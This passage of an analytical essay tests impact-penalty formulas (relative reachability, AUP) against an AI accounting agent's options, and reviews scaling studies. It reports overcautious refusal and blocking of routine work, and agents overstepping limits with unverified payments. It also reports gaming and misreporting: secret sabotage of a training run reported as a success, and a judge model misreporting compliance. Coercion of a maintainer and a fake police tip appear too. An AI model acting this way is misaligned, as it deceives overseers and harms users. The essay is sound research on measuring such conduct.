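| Manager | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Compliance office | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Regulator | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Press | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

In the columns where the message spreads, the compliance office informs the manager, the regulator contacts both of them, and everybody reads the newspaper. A message to the press therefore changes four facts permanently, compared with one fact for a message to the manager. Relative reachability ranks the recipients as most companies would, and AUP does the same except that it gives the manager and the compliance office equal scores.

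This result is better than one might expect from the earlier ties, but it depends on the message spreading in exactly this way. If the regulator investigates quietly, telling the regulator scores 0.5 under relative reachability, less than the 0.75 for telling the company's own compliance office.

The scores also fall for the wrong reason when the agent has already reported through another channel. If the regulator, the compliance office and the manager all know, telling the press adds only 0.06 under relative reachability and 0.2 under AUP. A lower score seems right if the regulator did nothing, since that is when the law starts to protect people who go to the press. But the score falls just as much if the regulator opened an inquiry the same afternoon, when there is much less reason to go to the press.

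Who receives a disclosure also affects AI models' behaviour. In an experiment with Kimi K2.5, *Why did my model do that* found signs that the model's disclosures depended on the recipient's stake in the company. A fact that records only that somebody was told would leave out the recipient's stake.

### Secretly doing the work badly

In a third simulation by Lynch and colleagues, an agent at an AI company has objected to a training run meant to remove a model's internal representations of introspection, and the project lead has overruled it. In the simulation run the researchers describe in detail, the agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, replaced the file that specified what to remove with a file of zeros. The training then ran for three hours and appeared to succeed, but it removed nothing. The agent reported success and admitted the change only when the project lead asked direct questions.

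Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered secretly in 11 of 20 runs and openly in another eight. Of the other 11 models, only Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly, in one run, but many sometimes blocked or altered the work and told the team. Lynch and colleagues consider open interference a problem too, but regard secret interference as the clearer sabotage risk.

The scores either rank secret and open replacement in the opposite order from judgments of drasticness or fail to separate them. Suppose two facts define each state: whether the agent has replaced the file, which it can reverse until the run starts, and whether the team knows, which is permanent once they do. If the agent replaces the file secretly, all four states remain reachable and the relative reachability score is 0. If it also tells the team, only two remain reachable and the score is 0.5, so the whole penalty comes from telling the team.

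Adding the goal "the team knows what the file contains" to AUP doesn't help, because an agent that hides the change could still confess later. The goal remains attainable, so the secret replacement scores 0. AUP has trouble with deception in general because a liar nearly always keeps the ability to tell the truth.

The secret change may even preserve an option. The training job was set to overwrite the existing model, so if there was no other copy, obeying the instruction would have made the old model unreachable, while the sabotage kept it essentially intact.

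### Threatening to refuse

Suppose the accounting agent tells the manager that it will file the report only if it receives the company's payment passwords. This threat moves no money and changes no files, and with the four original goals it scores 0 under AUP, the same as an open refusal.

The threat itself still scores 0 if one adds the goal "the agent holds the passwords" to make the two-sided version penalise the gain in power. Suppose the agent has one chance to make the demand, and the manager will give in with probability 0.4. The attainable value of the new goal is then 0.4 after the threat and also 0.4 if the agent stays silent, because it could make the same threat one step later.

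A successful threat does affect the score afterwards. Once the agent has the passwords, the value is 1, compared with 0.4 under inaction from the start. Averaged over five goals, that difference gives a score of 0.6/5, or 0.12. But a polite request with the same chance of success would get the same scores at every stage, because the score depends on the power the agent gains and not on whether it used coercion to get it.

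Lynch and colleagues recount a real case of coercion by an AI agent. After a maintainer of matplotlib, a plotting library, rejected the agent's code, it published a personal attack on the maintainer to pressure them into reversing the decision. An impact score might count the article because it was public, but not the demand behind it.

### Permission to do something irreversible

Demolishing a condemned building is irreversible. It scores 0.5 under relative reachability with two states, "standing" and "demolished", and 0.5 under AUP with the goals "the building stands" and "the site is clear". The scores are the same for a demolition crew with a permit and a vandal with a bulldozer, although only the vandal's act is drastic in the sense of going beyond what anybody authorised.

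Adding "the owner has a permit" to the description doesn't separate them. The permit exists whether or not the demolition goes ahead, so it cancels out when the formula compares the two situations.

A description of the outcome may also leave out the limits of a user's permission. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had users tell agents during small clean-up jobs that there was no need to ask for confirmation. The agents wrote this in notes, which they read before later simulated tasks with much higher stakes. In one example, an agent sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took unsafe actions in 66% to 81% of runs with the notes, depending on the type of task, compared with less than 1% without them.

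Liang and colleagues counted an irreversible action as unsafe if the agent took it without asking the user or running a check that would have revealed a problem. A payment that was unsafe because the agent hadn't asked would have been acceptable if the agent had sent it after the user answered its question. Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation would give the payment the same score in both cases.

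### An emergency call

Few people would call it drastic to ring the fire brigade about a real fire, but a false alarm is worse. To compare the two calls, suppose a fire in the office will destroy the ledgers unless the agent calls at once. Adding a fifth fact, "fire brigade called", to the original accounting case makes 32 states. AUP keeps its four goals.

| Call | RR, losses only | RR, two-sided | AUP, losses only | AUP, two-sided |
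|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is a fire | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| There is no fire | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Two-sided AUP ranks the real emergency call as more drastic than the false alarm, because it counts saving the ledgers as impact, just as it did with the disaster warning. Losses-only relative reachability gives the right order, but only because the fire has left fewer states to lose. It still gives the real call a score of 0.25, half its score for deleting the only copy of the ledgers on an ordinary day.

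How drastic a message seems depends a great deal on whether it is true. In October 2026, authorities said that an Anthropic model had sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder, according to the AFP report quoted in Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026). A genuine tip would have changed the same fact, "police told", just as permanently. A developer could make the scores distinguish the two tips by including a goal such as "the police have time for real leads", but would have to think of that goal beforehand.

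### What a comparison of two situations leaves out

Most of these results arise because both formulas only compare two situations. Losing a file, closing an account or disabling an off-switch changes what is possible afterwards, so at least one of the formulas can detect it. Judgments of drasticness also depend on how an act came about, which a comparison of the two situations usually doesn't show. For example, a permit, a lie or a threat can completely change the judgment without changing what the agent can still do.

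The actor's role is another example. Jubb's definition of whistleblowing excludes disclosures that a person is obliged to make, so a bookkeeper who reports fraud to the regulator is a whistleblower, but an auditor who sends the same letter as part of the job is not. Ethical Systems' *Internal Reporting* cites research by Waytz and colleagues on the conflict whistleblowers feel between loyalty to the company and justice. An outsider who found the company's ledgers by chance would owe it no such loyalty.

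Intention matters as well. Ethical Systems describes a classification of whistleblowers that includes altruists, people seeking revenge and people seeking a reward. All of them might send the regulator the same documents and get the same response, but the law can still treat them differently, as Britain's rule against personal gain does.

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an AI agent may act if each assumption behind the act meets one of three conditions: the agent has seen that it is true, the user has settled it, or the agent has told the user about it while the act can still be undone. Only the third condition requires reversibility, so an agent that deletes a folder on the user's explicit instruction, after checking that it is the right one, meets the standard even if the deletion is permanent.

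In another test, 13 agents could undo their actions in tasks where a search showed one matching record and mentioned a second. Agents that had previously held back acted more often. Of the 12 that acted, 11 told the user in no more than half of the cases where they acted. By this standard, a reversible act can still be wrong if the agent doesn't tell the user about it, even though its undiscounted reachability score would be 0.

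Developers who audit their models also use more than one score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes about 2,900 test sessions per model. Another model scored each session on several dozen dimensions, with separate ones for misuse and for deceiving users. The scores are meant for comparing models, so they don't prove that a single ranking of acts is impossible, but they do suggest that people who study this conduct closely find the distinctions useful.

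### Writing the missing features in as goals

A defender of AUP can reply that a developer could add these features to the list of goals. The deception example shows that such goals have to be about what the agent has done. "The manager knows the truth" is still attainable after a lie, so the list would need a goal that the lie makes unattainable, such as "the agent has never hidden an act from the manager".

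Suppose the developer adds that goal to the original four, along with "the agent has never acted without authority" and "the agent has never made a threat". Each of the seven goals is worth 1 if it holds at the end.

| Act | Goals lost | AUP score |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the concern, or refuse openly | None | 0 |
| Threaten to refuse unless it gets the passwords | No threats | 0.14 |
| Inform the regulator openly | Regulator not told, authority | 0.29 |
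| Secretly do the work badly | Openness, authority | 0.29 |
| Secretly delete the ledgers | Ledgers intact, openness, authority | 0.43 |

This ranking is far more sensible than the earlier ones, and a manager could read it and argue with it. It also distinguishes authorised demolition from vandalism, because only the vandal loses the ability to achieve the goal about authority.

Anyone who gives this reply concedes that these judgments don't follow from measuring what an act makes possible or impossible. Deleting the ledgers scores 0.43, of which 0.14 comes from the lost ledgers and 0.29 from two rules that somebody wrote and decided the agent had broken. The threat gets its whole score from a rule, and for these features the formula does little more than count violations.

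It also counts deceptions badly. After the first lie, "the agent has never hidden an act" can no longer be made true, so a second lie adds nothing to the penalty. This is the "what the hell effect" again. A developer could record each deception as a separate fact or keep a running total, but that would depart further from the original idea.

Someone also has to decide whether an act was authorised or hidden, and for an agent that acts thousands of times a day, that judge would probably be another AI model. Lynch and colleagues found that such judges aren't always neutral. They showed models transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether it had complied. Claude Opus 4.8 answered wrongly in 74.4% of calls when told that a "no", the correct answer, would be used to train the refusal out of future models, and in 3.3% when told that a "yes"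 would be used that way.

The transcripts concerned subjects that Claude models tend to care about, such as mass surveillance, so the error rate would probably be lower for routine bookkeeping. A stricter definition of compliance also reduced errors, and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly in 92.2% of calls. But a judge might sympathise with an agent that reports to a regulator, and if the judge called the report authorised, the report's score would fall from 0.29 to 0.14.

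## Computing the scores outside small simulated worlds

All the scores for the accounting case come from descriptions small enough to work through by hand. To use either formula in a real office, a developer would need a program that does the same calculation for an agent with access to email, files and payments.

### What an exact calculation needs

Both formulas need a list of possible states and a model of consequences, which gives the probability of each next state for every action. For relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues then work backwards from each target state y:

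R(y; y) = 1

R(x; y) = γ × the maximum, over all actions a, of the sum, over all next states z, of p(z | x, a) × R(z; y)

Here p(z | x, a) is the probability that action a leads from state x to state z. Suppose a message to the regulator bounces 20% of the time, the agent can try again, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If the regulator has not yet been told, the reachability of the state in which it knows is R = 0.9 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × R), or about 0.88. Someone has to supply the 20%, and similar probabilities for every other action in every state.

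The calculation also grows very quickly with the number of facts, because relative reachability compares states in pairs.

| Yes-or-no facts | States | Pairs of states |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 256 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 1.1 trillion |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | about 1.2 × 10²⁴ |

At four bytes per number, the full table for 20 facts takes about 4.4 terabytes. Twenty facts is not many for an office, since splitting the ledgers into months already brought the accounting case to 15.

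Size is less of an obstacle if the program only has to rank a few options. Scoring one act requires reachabilities from just two states, the baseline and the result of the act, which is about two million numbers for 20 facts. The program could also estimate the average from a sample of states. Without chance or discounting, a random sample of 1,000 would usually give a score within about 0.03 of the right one. If the facts don't affect one another, the formula 1 − 2^(−k) gives the answer without listing any states. But all these shortcuts depend on knowing the consequences of each act, and the formula fails if one fact affects another, for example if the agent can't file the report without the ledgers.

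Attainable utility preservation (AUP) needs one value function per goal, which gives the utility the agent could attain for that goal from each state. With four goals and 20 yes-or-no facts, that is about four million numbers, far fewer than the 1.1 trillion for relative reachability, and a neural network can approximate them. An agent can also learn these values by trial and error, without an explicit model of consequences. This works in a simulation, but an accounting agent can't report its employer a few thousand times to learn the usual consequences.

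### Small disturbances and other people

Lindner and colleagues point out that many real environments are chaotic, so a tiny disturbance can eventually change almost every detail. An email from the agent might make the manager leave for lunch a minute late, catch a different train and miss a call. Nearly everything is then different in a detailed comparison with a day on which the agent did nothing, so nearly every action gets a large penalty. The agent does nothing if the penalty has a high weight, and a weight low enough for the agent to act may be too low to prevent real harm.

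Chaos can also change how acts rank. Suppose the developer's list contains the original four goals and ten goals about coincidences, such as which train the manager catches. Nobody controls the coincidences, and each is equally likely to turn out either way. Even perfect predictions of the day with and without an act will show that any act changes about five of them. Raising the concern then scores 5/14, or 0.36, and informing the regulator scores 6/14, or 0.43. But if raising the concern happens to change six coincidences and informing the regulator changes four, the scores swap, and raising the concern counts as more drastic.

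Better prediction makes this problem worse because it reveals more differences. A coarser description helps somewhat, but Lindner and colleagues note that large features such as the weather can be just as sensitive. They suggest comparing probabilities instead of two particular courses of events. Each coincidence in the example has a probability of 0.5 whatever the agent does, so none of the ten affects the score. Raising the concern then scores 0, and informing the regulator scores 1/14, or about 0.07. In 2021 they knew of no penalty that worked this way.

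Predicting people remains difficult even when the agent uses probabilities, and people's reactions are the main effect of a disclosure. In the earlier comparison of four recipients, telling the compliance office scored 0.75 under relative reachability, while telling the regulator scored 0.5 if it investigated quietly and 0.875 if it contacted the company. If the chance that the regulator contacts the company is q, telling it scores 0.5 + 0.375q, which ranks as more drastic than telling the compliance office only if q is above two-thirds. An agent that has never dealt with this regulator has little basis for choosing between estimates of 50% and 80%, which give opposite rankings.

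### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a much harder test than the usual gridworlds. SafeLife is a set of computer-generated levels based on Conway's Game of Life, which is played on a grid of cells. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes alive, and a living cell with fewer than two or more than three dies. Removing one cell can therefore destroy a whole pattern many steps later. The agent earns points for creating or removing certain cells, while a hidden score measures how much it disturbs green patterns unrelated to its task.

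Reachability is especially hard to use in levels with random events because "nearly all visited states are unique", as Wainwright and Eckersley put it. To score side effects, they run the world for 1,000 steps after the agent has finished and do the same for a copy in which the agent never acted. They then compare where the green cells tend to be in each. This resembles the comparison of probabilities that Lindner and colleagues suggest, but it requires a world that one can run twice.

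The main attempt to scale up AUP is *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, in which Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli applied it to SafeLife levels with billions of possible states. They had the agent move at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress what it observed into a single number. Making that number large was the only auxiliary goal, because random goals like those used in the gridworlds would have taken far too long to learn. They then trained a second network for a million steps to estimate how well the agent could achieve this goal, and finally trained the agent on its task with the AUP penalty for about four million steps.

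| Task | Side effects, compared with an agent without a penalty | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green patterns nearby | 28% | more |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 11% more |
| Create cells, more green patterns nearby | 63% | fewer |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |

These are encouraging results for a goal that nobody chose and that has no obvious meaning. The 28% probably makes AUP look better than it is, because the researchers tuned their settings on that task. They also tested the agents on the levels they had trained them on. On the last two tasks, agents with a cruder penalty on every cell that differed from the start caused fewer side effects than AUP agents. But they earned fewer points, and usually none on the task with random cells.

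The researchers also tried two, four and eight auxiliary goals on the easiest task. Using more than two worked poorly, and they don't know why. The result surprised them because extra goals had reduced side effects in the gridworlds. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to rank objections, because the most sensible ranking of the accounting agent's options used seven goals, each with its own meaning.

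The SafeLife results also don't directly test a ranking, because they compare the total damage done by different agents and don't show whether the penalty was larger for the more damaging of two acts. The researchers add that an agent's auxiliary values may miss effects that occur far away from it. Most effects of a report to a regulator occur far from the agent that sends it.

### Penalties for one named harm

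Later in 2020, *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* used SafeLife to test another method on tasks that required creating or removing cells. Some recent studies of language-model agents build on side-effects research, but each deals with one particular harm. For example, *HarvestBench* (2026) cites both reachability and attainable-utility penalties but measures whether agents will spend extra fuel to avoid killing animals.

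*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) applied an explicit side-effect penalty to language-model agents that do favours for one another. Some favours could harm an absent team, and the penalty applied to those that did. The share of these risky favours that caused harm fell from 43.9% to 24.1%. The agents also granted fewer favours, down from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the success rate of the agents asking for help fell by the same 7 percentage points.

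This is decent evidence that a penalty can change what language-model agents do, but the researchers had to identify the harm first. They also tried automatic checks that told the agents when an edit had caused errors elsewhere. The results suggest that agents with this feedback can keep granting favours in safer ways. Tests reveal such errors in code within minutes, but it may take a year to learn whether a report to a regulator was a mistake.

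### Scores from several evaluating models

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the shape of the AUP penalty but replace its value functions with scores from several evaluators, which can be small language models:

penalty(s, a) = the sum, over all evaluators i, of |q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a₀)|

Here q_i(s, a) is the score that evaluator i gives to action a in state s, and a₀ is a default action. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of U(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a), where U is the agent's own rating of the action. After each step, the weight λ changes:

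new λ = λ + η × (loss − target)

The loss measures the last action's harm on a scale from 0 to 1, the target is the average loss the developer will accept, and η sets how fast the weight changes. The agent becomes more cautious after doing harm and less cautious after acting safely.

Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss can exceed the target only by an amount that shrinks towards zero as the agent takes more steps. The proof assumes that the default action is always harmless, but doing nothing often causes harm. The proof works because a large enough λ makes the agent choose the default every time. The guarantee would therefore hold even if the evaluators gave each action a fixed random score, as long as every action except the default had a penalty above zero. It covers how often the agent does harm, but is no evidence that worse acts get larger penalties.

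The researchers tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based adventure games in which players can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting someone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 evaluated Sonnet's options on harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The table shows the results for one game, averaged over ten runs of 100 steps.

| Method | Violations | Reward |
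|---|---|---|
| Always take the default | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The violation rates were close to the targets, and the loosest target cut violations by about 40% without reducing reward. But these games have no option to do nothing, so the default was the action with the fewest violations. Only violations beyond that number counted as losses, which makes the default harmless by definition. In a review of low-impact agents, Naiff and Goel ask researchers to state which part of the problem a solution depends on instead of assuming it away. Overman and Bayati do this by acknowledging that a suitable default can be hard to find.

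The method could run in an office today because it takes only a few extra model calls per option. In an invented example, three evaluators score the accounting agent's options from 0 to 10.

| Option | Honesty | Confidentiality | Care of records | Two-sided penalty | Losses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline silently (default) | 6 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Raise the concern | 10 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
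| File | 2 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Inform the regulator | 9 | 4 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Delete the ledgers | 5 | 10 | 0 | 11 | 11 |

The published, two-sided penalty is the same for raising a concern as for filing a report that may be false, because it treats a rise in the honesty evaluator's score the same as a fall. Counting only losses ranks the acts in a reasonable order. But in both versions the evaluators score each act directly and the formula adds up the results, without measuring what anyone can still do afterwards.

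### Grading actions by how to undo them

Another substitute uses reversibility without counting states. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) checks each tool call, such as a booking or a refund, before a language-model agent makes it. A person first records how to undo each kind of call, with a confidence w between 0 and 1.

| What the person has recorded | Score |
|---|---|
| Another call reverses it exactly | w |
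| It is reversible while some condition holds | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another call makes up for it at some loss | w × (1 − loss) |
| It uses something up for good | 0 |
| It has an effect outside the system | 0 |

A high score means that a call is easy to undo, so the scale runs in the opposite direction from a penalty. If a cancellation compensates for a booking with a loss of 0.1, and w is 0.95, the booking scores 0.855. When undoing a call takes several steps, the whole sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. POLAR blocks a call if the score is below 0.8 or if it finds no complete sequence of steps for undoing the call.

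Kang and colleagues tested this with six mostly small models in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The average task reward rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the six models improved on airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. Five of the six did worse on shop tasks, and one fell from 0.455 to 0.213. In the shop tasks, POLAR most often blocked calls to return or exchange delivered goods, which it classed as external side effects even though they are routine customer requests.

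Even the airline result is weak support for grading. In a further test on airline tasks, the researchers let POLAR recognise only exact reversals. The airline records contained none, so POLAR blocked almost every change. This raised the reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same test, so refusing more often could alone explain the full system's gain. The researchers also stress that task reward doesn't measure how much harm the system prevented.

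The five classes proposed by Waghmare and Sufi serve a similar purpose. They cover 536 tools on 20 servers that agents can connect to.

| Class | Meaning | Tools | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Changes nothing | 333 | Act freely |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | 31 | Act, then notify |
| R2 | The agent can make up for it at a known cost | 18 | Ask, or use an approved budget |
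| R3 | Recovery needs another person or open-ended effort | 39 | Ask every time |
| R4 | Nobody can reverse it or make up for it | 115 | Never act alone |

More than half of the tools that change anything are in R4. Deliberately sending content to outsiders is always R4, and a company can't lower its class. The other boundaries are less settled. Of the 150 tools sampled for Sufi's AI-assisted review, 34 were originally rated R4, while Sufi rated 65 as R4. Sufi is a co-author and approved most of the AI's suggestions in batches, so these figures don't show which set of ratings is more accurate.

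Waghmare and Sufi's recovery experiments also show a problem with counting reachable states. An agent edited a file, someone else made a later change, and the researchers then restored the saved copy. In all eight trials, this brought back the original text but erased the later change. Similarly, if an accounting agent alters a company's ledgers after Monday and a clerk then enters new invoices, restoring Monday's version deletes those invoices. Relative reachability credits the agent for being able to return to Monday's state, but the company needs both Monday's records and the new invoices.

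### The customer email and the report to the regulator

Suppose the accounting agent emails a customer about the office's opening hours. This email belongs in R4 with a report of suspected fraud to the regulator, because both recipients are outsiders. Deleting the only copy of the ledgers is also in R4. POLAR also scores all three actions 0 if its records describe email as an external side effect. *Small agents should know what their tools do* similarly calls sending an email "destructive", because the recipients have read it, and puts it in the same category as deleting data and paying money.

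Krakovna and colleagues developed relative reachability because the older penalty was the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. These schemes have the same problem. If a job includes one routine email to a customer, POLAR's score for the whole sequence is 0, and adding a report to the regulator or deleting the ledgers can't lower it. Waghmare and Sufi classify a call by its least reversible consequence, so once one consequence puts a call in the highest class, further consequences can't change its class.

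A coarse scale may be good enough for these schemes, which are meant to decide when an agent should stop and ask. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues similarly suggested treating a large penalty as a signal to consult the designer. But in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, Alfredo Metere calls it untenable to have a person approve every irreversible call, because busy operators will approve everything. When Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to 1,209 recorded runs without attacks, the agent would have had to ask 1,904 times. Their finer classes did not reduce the number of requests, since a simple rule that distinguishes reading from writing would have required 1,895.

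Metere would instead let an agent make an irreversible call without asking, provided a reviewer had already approved both the kind of call and its target. If a company approved emails to customers but not to the regulator, the agent would ask before contacting the regulator but not before answering a customer. This gives the developer the distinction they wanted, but it comes from the list of approved recipients, because both messages have the same reversibility score.

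### Scores based on what the agent believes

Nayebi's version of AUP, which compares the agent's beliefs before and after an act, takes much less computation than a table of states. With four auxiliary functions such as "the regulator has not been told", the agent needs only four probabilities before the act and four after it. The single-step version needs no planning, because it covers only what is true right after the act.

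For language models, Nayebi suggests measuring impact as the distance between the model's internal representations of two situations, which takes a single pass through the network. This distance only measures how differently the model represents the situations, so researchers would still have to test whether it is greater between reporting to the regulator and staying silent than between emailing a customer and staying silent. Nayebi reports that the method works for chats of about 4,000 tokens, or a few thousand words, and expects agents that work with tools for hours to need richer training data.

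Nayebi also proves a limit on the chance that an agent with imperfectly learned objectives will act without approval, lie or take an irreversible step over many rounds. The proof requires three safety margins to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the combined weight of the agent's objectives, where γ is the discount factor. One margin can't be larger than the weight of the low-impact objective, and the combined weight is more than four times that, because three other objectives have even larger weights. So 8γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1, which means γ must be below 1/9. Such an agent would value a reward two steps away at about 1% of its size or less, so the proof doesn't cover an agent that plans a week's accounting.

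### What the undecidability result covers

Nayebi's paper also includes a proof about corrigibility, which means that an agent accepts correction and shutdown. Nayebi proves that no program can correctly decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent has a chance of ever violating corrigibility. This result might seem to rule out scores of this kind.

The proof relies on the halting problem, Alan Turing's result that no program can decide for every other program whether it eventually stops. For any program P, there is an agent that runs P and misbehaves if and only if P stops. A method that could always predict whether such agents will misbehave would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

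The result covers a single method that has to work for every possible agent, with no limit on time. It doesn't rule out proving that a particular agent is safe, and it isn't about relative reachability or AUP scores. When the number of states is finite and the consequences are known, a program can always calculate both scores, although it may take far too long.

Nayebi also argues that checking whether an agent will violate corrigibility becomes tractable if the check covers only a fixed number of steps. The checking program needs a complete description of the agent and its environment. For the accounting agent, that description would have to include how the manager and the regulator respond to what the agent tells them.
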